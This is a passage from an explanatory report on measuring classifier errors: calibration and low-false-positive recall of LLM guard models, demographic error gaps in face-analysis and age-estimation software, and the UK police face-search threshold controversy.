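*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. Even the best had average calibration errors of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a similar average of 13% for four guards on benchmarks that did not overlap with their known training data. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports 8.75% for its own guard, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers in that comparison, but their confidence was less reliable. These figures come from different test sets, so they do not show whether calibration has improved since 2024.

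Guards can also give confident scores to text that people disagree about. Tasawong and colleagues included "sensitive" prompts and answers, many of which their annotators could not agree on. The three guards they examined often scored these as clearly safe or clearly harmful rather than in between.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by one number fitted for each model. With a temperature of 2.7, a score of 99% becomes 85%. Hu found that this reduced the calibration error of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It did not change any decisions at a cutoff of 0.5, because scores stay on the same side of 50%. It also preserves the order of the scores, so the ROC curve and the available trade-offs between misses and false alarms stay the same.

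Calibration on a balanced test does not carry over to traffic where harm is rare. In the normal example, a prompt with a score of 3.09 has a 98.7% chance of being harmful if half of all prompts are harmful, but only a 7% chance if one in a thousand is. To set the threshold at the point where a prompt becomes more likely harmful than not on such traffic, a developer would have to raise it to about 3.73, and the guard would then miss almost 40% of harmful prompts.

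### Recall at a false positive rate of 1%

Some safety classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that this generally improves accuracy but reduces recall at low false positive rates. They trained Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and tested it on nine sets of prompts and answers. With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was 80.6% and its recall 76.9%, but it wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless cases. When they raised the threshold to allow only 1% false positives, recall fell to 13.8%. Without reasoning, recall at the same false positive rate was 40.0%.

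The researchers attribute this to scores that move towards 0 or 1 as the model reasons. In one case, a different model initially gave a harmless prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe, but raised its estimate to 99% by the end of its reasoning. No threshold can remove errors like this without also missing many of the harmful cases that score about as high.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same problem in a guard for images and text. With reasoning, 99.8% of the guard's scores were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate. A version that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling, and left the operator more room to adjust the threshold.

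Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works worse still. Chegini and colleagues tested the general-purpose reasoning model QwQ-32B with its reasoning switched off. At 1% false positives, its average recall was 10.0% using stated confidence and 30.6% using word probabilities. Models tend to state only a few different values. If 3% of harmless prompts share the highest value, no threshold can flag just 1% of them.

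In hallucination detection, the classifier looks for answers that the source text does not support. In tests of this task, averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning matched or beat the better of the two methods, both in accuracy and in recall at a 1% false positive rate. Reasoning may therefore still be useful if the final score does not depend on it alone.

### Comparing guards at their own cutoffs

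Hu ran four guards on the same set of items, about half harmful and half harmless, from six public benchmarks. The last column here is calculated from the two error rates.

| Guard | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed | Accuracy on an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 88.0% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 80.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 73.0% |

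WildGuard made fewer errors of both kinds than Aegis, although both models' training data overlapped with part of the test. The other comparisons are harder to judge. Aegis was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 but wrongly flagged almost four times as many harmless items. If Llama Guard 3's scores for harmful and harmless items followed normal curves of equal width, lowering its threshold until it also flagged 18.7% of harmless items would raise its recall to about 88%, compared with 83% for Aegis. The accuracy ranking may reflect the models' thresholds more than their ability to recognize harm. Settling this would require testing the models at equal false positive rates.

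Operators who have to use the default cutoffs can compare classifiers by their weighted errors instead. Hu weights false alarms by the share of cases that are harmless, and misses by the share that are harmful and by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. When 1% of prompts are harmful, WildGuard does better than Llama Guard 3 on this measure only if a miss is at least 35 times as bad as a false alarm.

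Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guards on 7,232 prompts. The firm worked with NVIDIA, whose guards were among those tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently. The benchmark plots recall against the share of safe prompts let through, and some guards catch more harm but also block more harmless prompts. Every answer is reduced to safe or unsafe, so each guard appears as a single point and readers cannot see how it would perform at another threshold. Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" class that operators can choose whether to flag, and *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports false positive rates both ways.

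False positive rates also depend on which harmless prompts the evaluator chose. *SingProbe Technical Report* gives rates of about 1% or less for Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard on five ordinary datasets, far below the 13.1% that Hu measured for WildGuard on a set that included harmless prompts written to provoke false alarms. Ordinary test prompts can instead understate the false positive rate for real users. When Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, the detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

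## What did face-analysis tests find when they counted errors by group?

In the guard model example, one group of users received extra false alarms because their harmless prompts scored higher on average. Researchers have measured real gaps of this kind in face-analysis software by running the same product on photos of different groups of people and counting each group's errors separately.

### Gender Shades

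In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that classify the person in a photo as female or male. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a computer-vision company based in China.

Common test sets of the time contained few dark-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government set meant to be geographically diverse, they made up only 4.4% of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) that ranked high for the share of women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the researchers counted the three darkest as "darker" and the rest as "lighter". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this set.

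Overall accuracy was 93.7% for Microsoft, 90.0% for Face++ and 87.9% for IBM. The table gives the share of each group that the products misclassified.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

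(The four group rates for Face++ imply an overall error rate of about 9.2%, slightly below the published 10.0%.)

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, who accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Counting by skin type alone would have hidden much of this. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but 0.7% of the men and 34.5% of the women.

The overall figures also depend on who was in the test. With IJB-A's mix of people and the same error rates for each group, Microsoft's overall accuracy would have been 97.8% and IBM's 94.9%, but IBM's product would still have misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

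Photo quality could explain part of the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and varied less in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose portraits were of consistent quality. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. The group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to show that their true error rate was near zero. But it also included about 190 darker-skinned men, so dark skin alone can't explain the errors. The researchers suggest that the training photos may have included too few examples of darker-skinned women's facial shapes, or of how they present their gender.

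Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The companies could not have trained on the test portraits because they did not have them. The gap in error rates between Microsoft's best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5, but IBM's was still 16.7. Face++ improved most on darker-skinned women, by 30.4 points. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test, so this improvement accounted for about 6.5 points of the product's 8.3-point gain in overall accuracy.

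The follow-up also covered two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product had an overall error rate of 8.7% but misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. For Kairos, the rates were 6.6% and 22.5%. Kairos could have advertised 93.4% accuracy, almost the same as Microsoft's in 2017, and its error rate for darker-skinned women was also close to Microsoft's. These rates exclude photos in which the software found no face.

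### Classifying gender and recognizing a person

*Gender Shades* did not test face recognition, although many people have cited it as evidence that face recognition is inaccurate. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a NIST report also known as IR 8280, points this out and describes how face recognition differs from what *Gender Shades* tested.

A gender classifier assigns one photo to one of two categories set by its developer. Recognition software converts each photo into a list of numbers, calculates a similarity score for two such lists, and compares that score with a threshold, without having a category for any particular person. A gender classifier might label a woman as a man while recognition software correctly distinguishes her from everyone else, or the classifier might be right and the recognition software wrong.

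The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If recognition software fails to match a phone's owner, the owner can try again. A false match may let a stranger into the phone or, in a police search, lead officers to investigate the wrong person.

### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were police mugshots, photos from applications for immigration benefits and visas, and photos that border officers took of arriving travelers. Only the mugshots were labeled by race. For the other images, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

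The tests used the same threshold for all groups, as most operators do. Many academic studies compare groups at equal false positive rates, which effectively gives each group its own threshold. This hides differences in false positives and produces miss rates that don't match those of a system with a single threshold.

False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the application photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans, but some algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces. In one-to-one comparisons, women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and old people.

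In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest miss rates of any racial group but higher false positive rates than white people. An evaluator who counted only misses might have concluded that the software worked best for Black people. A single threshold can produce both results if pairs of photos from one group tend to get higher similarity scores, whether or not they show the same person. The researchers caution that the low miss rates might have another explanation, such as less time between the photos being compared.

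Which groups had the most misses also depended on the photos. On mugshots, misses were most common for Asian people and American Indians. On the lower-quality border photos, they were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. A group's miss rate therefore depends on the software, the camera and the people photographed, and may not apply at another site.

NIST tested searches on a database of 1.6 million mugshots and found more false positives for Black women, though not with every algorithm. It considers false positives in searches particularly important because they can lead to false accusations. If the operator sets no threshold, every search for someone outside the database produces false candidates, whatever the person's group. Any difference between groups in wrongful accusations then depends on the people who review the candidates, and NIST did not test those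 reviewers.

### Why good photographs do not prevent false matches

On its current page about the subject, NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency gives different causes for the two kinds of error.

Face-recognition systems miss a match when two photos of the same person look too different, often because the photography is poor. Under-exposure mainly affects people with dark skin, and over-exposure mainly affects people with fair skin. A camera not adjusted for height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Better lighting and cameras can reduce these errors.

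False matches happen mainly because two people have similar faces, and a perfect photo doesn't change that. Identical twins are the extreme case. The software's similarity scores also depend on its training. If its training photos included few people from some region, it may be worse at telling them apart and give higher scores to pairs of different people from that region. The scores are then shifted as in the guard-model example, and a threshold that suits other groups will let through too many false matches.

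The 2019 results fit this explanation. On the application photos, misses were so rare that the researchers struggled to measure differences between groups, but false positive rates differed between countries by a factor of 100. The low rates for East Asian faces in some Chinese algorithms suggest that training data matters, since Chinese developers probably train on more East Asian faces. But NIST did not retrain any algorithm or examine the training data, so the test did not establish the cause.

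Poor photos can also cause false matches. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, includes an example of two different people whose photos received a high similarity score when one image was only 32 by 24 pixels. False matches also became more common when people turned their heads away from the camera. An operator can prevent these errors by rejecting bad images, but reducing the differences between groups that remain in good portraits requires better software or a higher threshold.

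### Current rates at one threshold per algorithm

NIST now publishes group error rates for every algorithm in its one-to-one test, in a table last updated in March 2025. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. It then measures the false match rate for each of 50 groups, which combine two sexes, five age bands and five regions of birth. Each comparison is between two people from the same group. The table lists the lowest and highest of the 50 rates and several measures of their spread.

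The false positive rate depends heavily on which people are paired. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairs of people of the same age, sex and race produced false positives about 100 times as often as random pairs.

At its fixed threshold, the algorithm innovatrics_011 wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, according to the explanatory slides for NIST's tables. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* listed its developer among the most accurate in March 2026, when NIST's one-to-one test covered more than 350 algorithms.

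The table compares this with a second one-to-one algorithm and with one of the search algorithms in the slides. The rates for mt_003 come from the logarithms in NIST's chart for six countries.

| Algorithm | Group with few false matches | Group with the most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| innovatrics_011, one-to-one | Polish men aged 20–35: 1 in 16,000 | Nigerian women over 65: 1 in 72 | about 220 |
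| mt_003, one-to-one | Chinese men aged 20–35: 1 in 76,000 | Indian women over 65: 1 in 150 | about 500 |
| NIST's example of a search algorithm | Eastern European men: 1 in 1,300 | East Asian women: 1 in 16 | about 80 |

Much of the gap appears only when region, sex and age are combined. Another NIST chart for innovatrics_011 covers only men aged 20 to 35. The rate is one in 24,000 for Poland (slightly different from the figure in the first chart), about one in 3,700 for India and one in 1,550 for Ghana. Ghana's rate is about 15 times Poland's, whereas the rate for old Nigerian women is 220 times the rate for young Polish men. An evaluator who reported results by region alone would understate the problem for old women, just as Face++'s average for darker-skinned people understated its errors on darker-skinned women.

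At the same threshold, the same software correctly classifies 99.99% of pairs of young Polish men and 98.6% of pairs of old Nigerian women. Both figures look high, but 98.6% accuracy would be a serious weakness in a border check or a banking app.

### How the database changes a group's risk

A search compares a face with many others, so its false positives depend on both the software and who is in the database. In a simple example from NIST, the database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of women and one in 10 million pairs of men, and never matches a woman with a man. Multiplying each rate by the number of people of that sex gives a false positive identification rate of 20,000 / 100,000 = 20% for women and 80,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.8% for men. If the operator runs 1,000 searches for women and 1,000 for men, none of whom are in the database,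 about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will match someone, so women will account for 96% of the false positives despite being a fifth of the database.

NIST tested face searches against a database of about 728,000 border photos of 350,000 people. It searched with higher-quality portraits of 654,000 people, some of whom were in the database, and divided them into eight groups by sex and region of birth. With some algorithms, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women, and the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. With others, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

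The ratios of 200 and 19 partly reflect the composition of the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Most false matches are between people of the same group, so dividing each group's false match rate by its number of women in the database gives a rough idea of how well the software tells those women apart. After this adjustment, the ratio falls from 200 to about 60 for East Asian women and rises from 19 to about 50 for West African women. This assumes that the algorithms compare the search photo with each database photo separately, and that the groups have similar numbers of photos per person. In a database with more West African women, the software would make more false matches for them than NIST's raw figures suggest. NIST warns that the raw rates do not carry over to other databases.

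### Do the most accurate algorithms have small differentials?

Perhaps large gaps are a problem only for mediocre software, and an operator can avoid them by buying one of the most accurate algorithms.

Grother and colleagues report as an important result that inaccurate algorithms increase the differences in misses between groups. If an algorithm misses only 0.5% of people overall, a group that makes up a tenth of the test cannot have a miss rate above 5%, and in practice the gaps between groups are usually much smaller.

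Some evidence supports the same claim for false positives. In the 2019 test, several developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied search algorithms with no detectable differences between groups. NEC's algorithm was also the most accurate of all on many measures. NIST concluded that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. Unlike a phone that compares two photos, search software can use its database to reduce differences between groups. For instance, it could require a higher score when a face resembles many people in the database.

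But one-to-one software can do well too. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, an Idemia algorithm that ranked fourth in three categories of NIST's one-to-one test in 2022 had nearly identical false match rates across groups. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest search algorithm came first in most of NIST's scenarios, including a search of 12 million identities, and was also "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives. These are the company's own summaries of NIST's results, and operators cannot learn from "top tier" how large the remaining gap is.

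The 2022 announcement also contains evidence against the general claim. Idemia said its algorithm was the fairest of the 100 most accurate, so the other 99 had larger gaps by the measure it used. NIST's figures for innovatrics_011 show that a highly ranked developer's algorithm can have a false match rate 200 times as high for one group as for another.

NIST ranks one-to-one algorithms by how often they miss a true match when all are set to the same overall false match rate, so an algorithm could rank first even if most of its false matches involve people from a few groups. In 2019, Grother and colleagues acknowledged that NIST's tests mainly gave developers an incentive to reduce overall misses, and they planned to report results that would also push developers to equalize false positives across groups.

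In June 2026, Grother said that a face search succeeds "100% of the time" if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the photo is fairly recent, unmanipulated and of adequate quality, and the database contains a matching photo. He still listed demographics among the caveats, along with twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks. Because the figure covers only people who are in the database, it doesn't measure the risk to someone who isn't.

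A highly accurate algorithm will therefore probably have only small differences in misses between groups, but operators have to check false positives separately. NIST declined to average its 2019 results across algorithms, comparing such an average to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. It advised operators to know their own algorithm and, if possible, test it on their own images.

### Age checks under Challenge-25

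Facial age estimation, a different task from recognition, also serves as a safety check. Under a Challenge-25 policy with a legal limit of 18, a 17-year-old passes only if the software overestimates their age by at least eight years, and a 14-year-old only if it does so by at least eleven. This is why the ROC algorithm in the first section was about five times as likely to pass a 17-year-old as a 14-year-old.

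The lowest published rate at which an age-estimation algorithm wrongly passed minors under Challenge-25 fell from 4.7% in May 2024 to 1.7% in May 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* attributes the new rate to the German developer Dermalog and gives a margin of one percentage point either way. The 1.7% figure combines minors of different ages, so the rate for 17-year-olds is probably higher.

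Error rates can differ between groups if the software systematically overestimates or underestimates some groups' ages. Suppose its errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of four years. If the estimates are right on average, 2.3% of 17-year-olds will appear to be 25 or older. For a group whose estimates are two years too high on average, the rate is 6.7%. The same error benefits adults in that group, since the share of 30-year-olds who have to prove their age because they appear younger than 25 falls from 10.6% to 4.0%.

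The mean absolute error would rise only from 3.2 to 3.6 years, although the share of 17-year-olds who pass would almost triple. If the software instead underestimated a group's ages by two years, the mean absolute error would also be 3.6 years, but only 0.6% of the group's 17-year-olds would pass, and 23% of its 30-year-olds would have to prove their age. To distinguish the two cases, an evaluator needs to know the direction of the errors. The August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues has separate tables of average signed and absolute errors by demographic group for each of 33 algorithms. It also reports how often each algorithm accepts people under Challenge-25, with separate results for application and border photos.

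Error rates still differ by sex in the newest results. An algorithm that Entrust submitted in 2026 wrongly challenged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. The rate for women may be lower because the software estimates their ages more precisely, or because it tends to overestimate them, in which case more under-age girls would pass. The operator would need the false positive rates for girls and boys to tell which explanation is right.

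Results by region of birth are also improving. Biometric Update reports that Innovatrics reduced its mean absolute error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. NIST marks errors above that level in yellow. The company's errors were already low for East Asian, Eastern European and South East Asian men. But groups with similar average errors can have very different pass rates, as the example shows.

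The best algorithm depends on what the operator wants to avoid. These were some of the leaders in May 2026:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewest minors wrongly passed under Challenge-25 | Dermalog, 1.7% |
| Fewest women wrongly challenged | Entrust, 6.0%, the lowest rate so far |
| Fewest men wrongly challenged | Entrust, 12.8%, the second-lowest rate so far |
| Average error for ages 13 to 16 | Cognitec, among the top five |

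An alcohol retailer that wants to stop minors from buying would look first at the rate in the top row. One that mainly wants to avoid annoying adult customers might prefer Entrust's software, but would have to check how many minors it lets through. A website with an age limit of 16 needs to tell 13-year-olds from 16-year-olds, so neither figure helps it much. It would look at the errors for that age band, where a developer can do well without having the best Challenge-25 results.

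The operator can also change the challenge age. If estimation errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of four years, raising it from 25 to 28 would reduce the share of 17-year-olds who pass from 2.3% to 0.3%, but would increase the share of 30-year-olds who have to prove their age from 10.6% to 31%. NIST publishes false positive rates for challenge ages of 25, 28 and 31. In its Challenge-28 tables, it counts people aged 14 to 20 as under-age, which corresponds to a legal limit of 21. Both the threshold and the under-age group therefore differ from those used for the Challenge-25 rates, so an operator with a legal limit of 18 cannot compare the two sets of rates directly.

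## What happened when British police changed the threshold of a face search?

British police can search for an unknown suspect's face in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system says that forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, typically with images from CCTV, phones, doorbells or social media. The database contains photos of people police have detained, so an old arrest and a resemblance can make someone a possible suspect. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that false matches were much more common for some groups than for others. They ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order a month later.

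### A test with 401 volunteers

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the search software, which comes from the company Cognitec. The NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates by group at five thresholds.

The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers recruited through the Police Cadets and agencies for actors and extras. The volunteers posed for custody-style portraits and for smartphone and camera pictures indoors and outdoors, and all but one also took selfies. The researchers added a portrait of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody photos from the Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. They ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database and 3,914 with it left out.

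With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. In two of the other three, the right person came second, and in one the software could not process the photo. Results were almost identical for every group. But the 99.91% figure covers only searches for people in the database.

The next table shows the search results with a threshold. A false positive is a search that returned a candidate when the person wasn't in the database.

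| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

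Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the share of correct identifications by less than one percentage point, but multiplied false positives by twelve. At 0.7, more than two-thirds of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody else.

At a threshold of 0.8, false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, a ratio that news reports have often repeated. But the white women's rate of 0.1% corresponds to about one false positive in roughly 800 searches, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. At 0.7, where errors were much more common, the ratio was about 5, but the gap between the two rates was 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at 0.8.

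False positive rates varied with sex and age as well as ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 5.5% for Black people overall but 0.4% for Black men. It was 5.3% for Asian men and 3.0% for Asian women, although NPL could not rule out that this difference was due to chance. The rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

### Unequal misses at 0.9

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives, so the groups no longer differed in that kind of error. But they now differed in how often the software correctly identified them. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83.0%.

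Asian volunteers had more false positives than white volunteers at 0.8 and fewer misses at 0.9, which resembles the guard-model example in which one group's scores are all higher than everyone else's. Black volunteers had more of both errors than white volunteers, which higher scores alone cannot explain. The software was worse at telling Black volunteers apart, so a separate threshold for them would have reduced one error only by increasing the other.

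Between these extremes, a threshold of 0.85 did well on the volunteers' photos. The software found 96.8% of Black volunteers and 96.9% of white volunteers. The false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and at most 0.4% for any other combination of sex and ethnicity. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of all false positives and lowered the rate of correct identifications by 1.6 percentage points.

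### The mix of people police search for

A false match in this kind of search directly affects the person in the database whose photo the software returns, not the person in the CCTV picture, who remains unidentified. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police are looking for.

NPL calculated each group's share of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.7, first assuming that police searched equally often for each group, then assuming that their searches were distributed according to arrest figures. The third column comes from those arrest figures.

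| Group | Share of false candidates, equal searches | Share of searches, following arrests | Share of false candidates, following arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

White men go from the smallest share of false candidates to the largest, even though the software is the same. NPL concluded that the mix of people in the search pictures can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

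That conclusion holds for the overall make-up of the false candidates, but a different mix of searches does not make the software better at recognizing Black women. Under the arrest figures, Black women account for 1% of searches and 9% of false candidates, while white men account for 69% of searches and 29% of false candidates. A force that only counted its false candidates might conclude that the software was least accurate for white men.

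The mix of searches also changes the headline rate. If each group is searched equally often, 34% of searches for people outside the database return a candidate at this threshold. With the arrest mix, the rate is 13%, because most searches are then for white men, on whom the software makes the fewest errors.

### A higher threshold for one month

The Home Office already had some evidence of unequal errors. When it tested the search algorithm after a 2021 update, it found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups, according to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey.

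In September 2024, police chiefs learned from an NPL review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered the threshold raised enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

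The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Its lead for the database later said that the decision to return to the lower threshold "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public, according to the news site DESIblitz. Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

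How much the police lost depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. The two percentages do not show this, but NPL's rates allow a rough estimate. If those rates held for police pictures as well as the volunteers' photos, and the higher threshold was 0.9, there would be no false positives. The 14% of searches that returned a match would all have found the right person, and allowing for a few misses, the right person would have been in the database in about 15% of searches. Almost all of those people would also have come up at the old threshold, making up about 15 of the 56 percentage points. The other 41 points would be searches that returned only wrong people. On these assumptions, the higher threshold removed about 40 misleading results for every correct one.

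The police could fairly object that CCTV stills are often worse than the volunteers' large, sharp photos, so a strict threshold might have rejected many real suspects. NPL notes that an operator may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of the images. To find out, the police would have to follow up a sample of the candidates that the higher threshold removed and count how many were the right person.

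The size of the database also matters, and the national database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If the software compares the search picture with each photo independently, then by the formula from the first section, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test becomes 19% in the national database, and 2.7% becomes 94%. These are not forecasts, because the national database does not have equal numbers of each group and the search pictures differ. But NPL's low percentages do not apply to a much larger database.

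The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office says that at the police's operational setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of the test searches for people in the database. In NPL's results, that was true only at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, which suggests that forces use a threshold in that range. False positives differed most between groups at those thresholds, although the Home Office describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

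### Publication and the regulator's response

The Home Office published NPL's results on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had heard about it only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, since the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She also asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" so that the ICO could decide what to do next, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

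The ICO has since audited five forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that they complied with data protection rules less often in retrospective searches, which use existing pictures, than in live facial recognition. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, said of the affair that meaningful oversight requires the prompt publication of relevant research.

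### Would a better algorithm solve the problem?

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers, the same number of searches and a database of about the same size.

Idemia's software made no errors over a range of thresholds. Its scores run on a different scale from Cognitec's. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest score for a wrong person was 3,051. With any threshold between the two, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and returned nobody for the rest, so its accuracy did not differ between groups.

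Outside this range, the differences returned. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 5% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the test was too small to establish a difference by ethnicity. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 95% of people overall, but 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The department's published summary says only that there are settings without significant variation.

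The new software treats groups more equally than the old Cognitec software, even at comparable false positive rates. At a threshold of 2,212, the new software returned a false match in 2.0% of searches for people outside the database. The rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. At the threshold where Cognitec's overall rate was 2.7%, its rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women.

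In 2023, NPL tested a third system, NEC's NeoFace, for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, using the same volunteers. NeoFace also showed an imbalance between groups at lower thresholds. A claim that a face-search system is fair therefore means little unless it specifies the threshold.

A test without errors also leaves some uncertainty about the false positive rate in a database of 19 million photos. Even if all 3,914 searches for people outside the test database had involved different people, zero false positives would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. That rate could rise to 8% in a database 100 times as large.

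The trend in the scores suggests a much lower figure. In the test, the false positive rate fell from 10% to 1% as the threshold rose from 1,860 to 2,343. If it kept falling tenfold about every 480 points, the rate at a threshold of 3,500 would be about 0.004% in the test and 0.4% in the national database. Both estimates apply only to pictures as good as the volunteers'.

In December 2025, the Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the Idemia algorithm early in 2026. Its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results says that the department will base the settings on NPL's findings and other evidence, and monitor accuracy and fairness in use. Police inspectors who reported in November 2026 still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so buying better software had not yet solved the problem in the searches they examined.

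### How well do officers check the results?

The Home Office's main defense of the existing system is that people make the decisions. A trained operator first compares the returned photos with the search picture. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. The Home Office says police must treat results as intelligence, not evidence, and that forces have reissued training and guidance since the test.

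Review of this kind can remove false matches, but the NPL tests don't show how many, because the laboratory examined only the software. The task may also be harder than it sounds, because the software searches millions of faces for the ones that most resemble the suspect, and the wrong ones will often be lookalikes. As with a second guard model, an error rate measured on ordinary pairs of faces would understate how often the reviewer errs on these.

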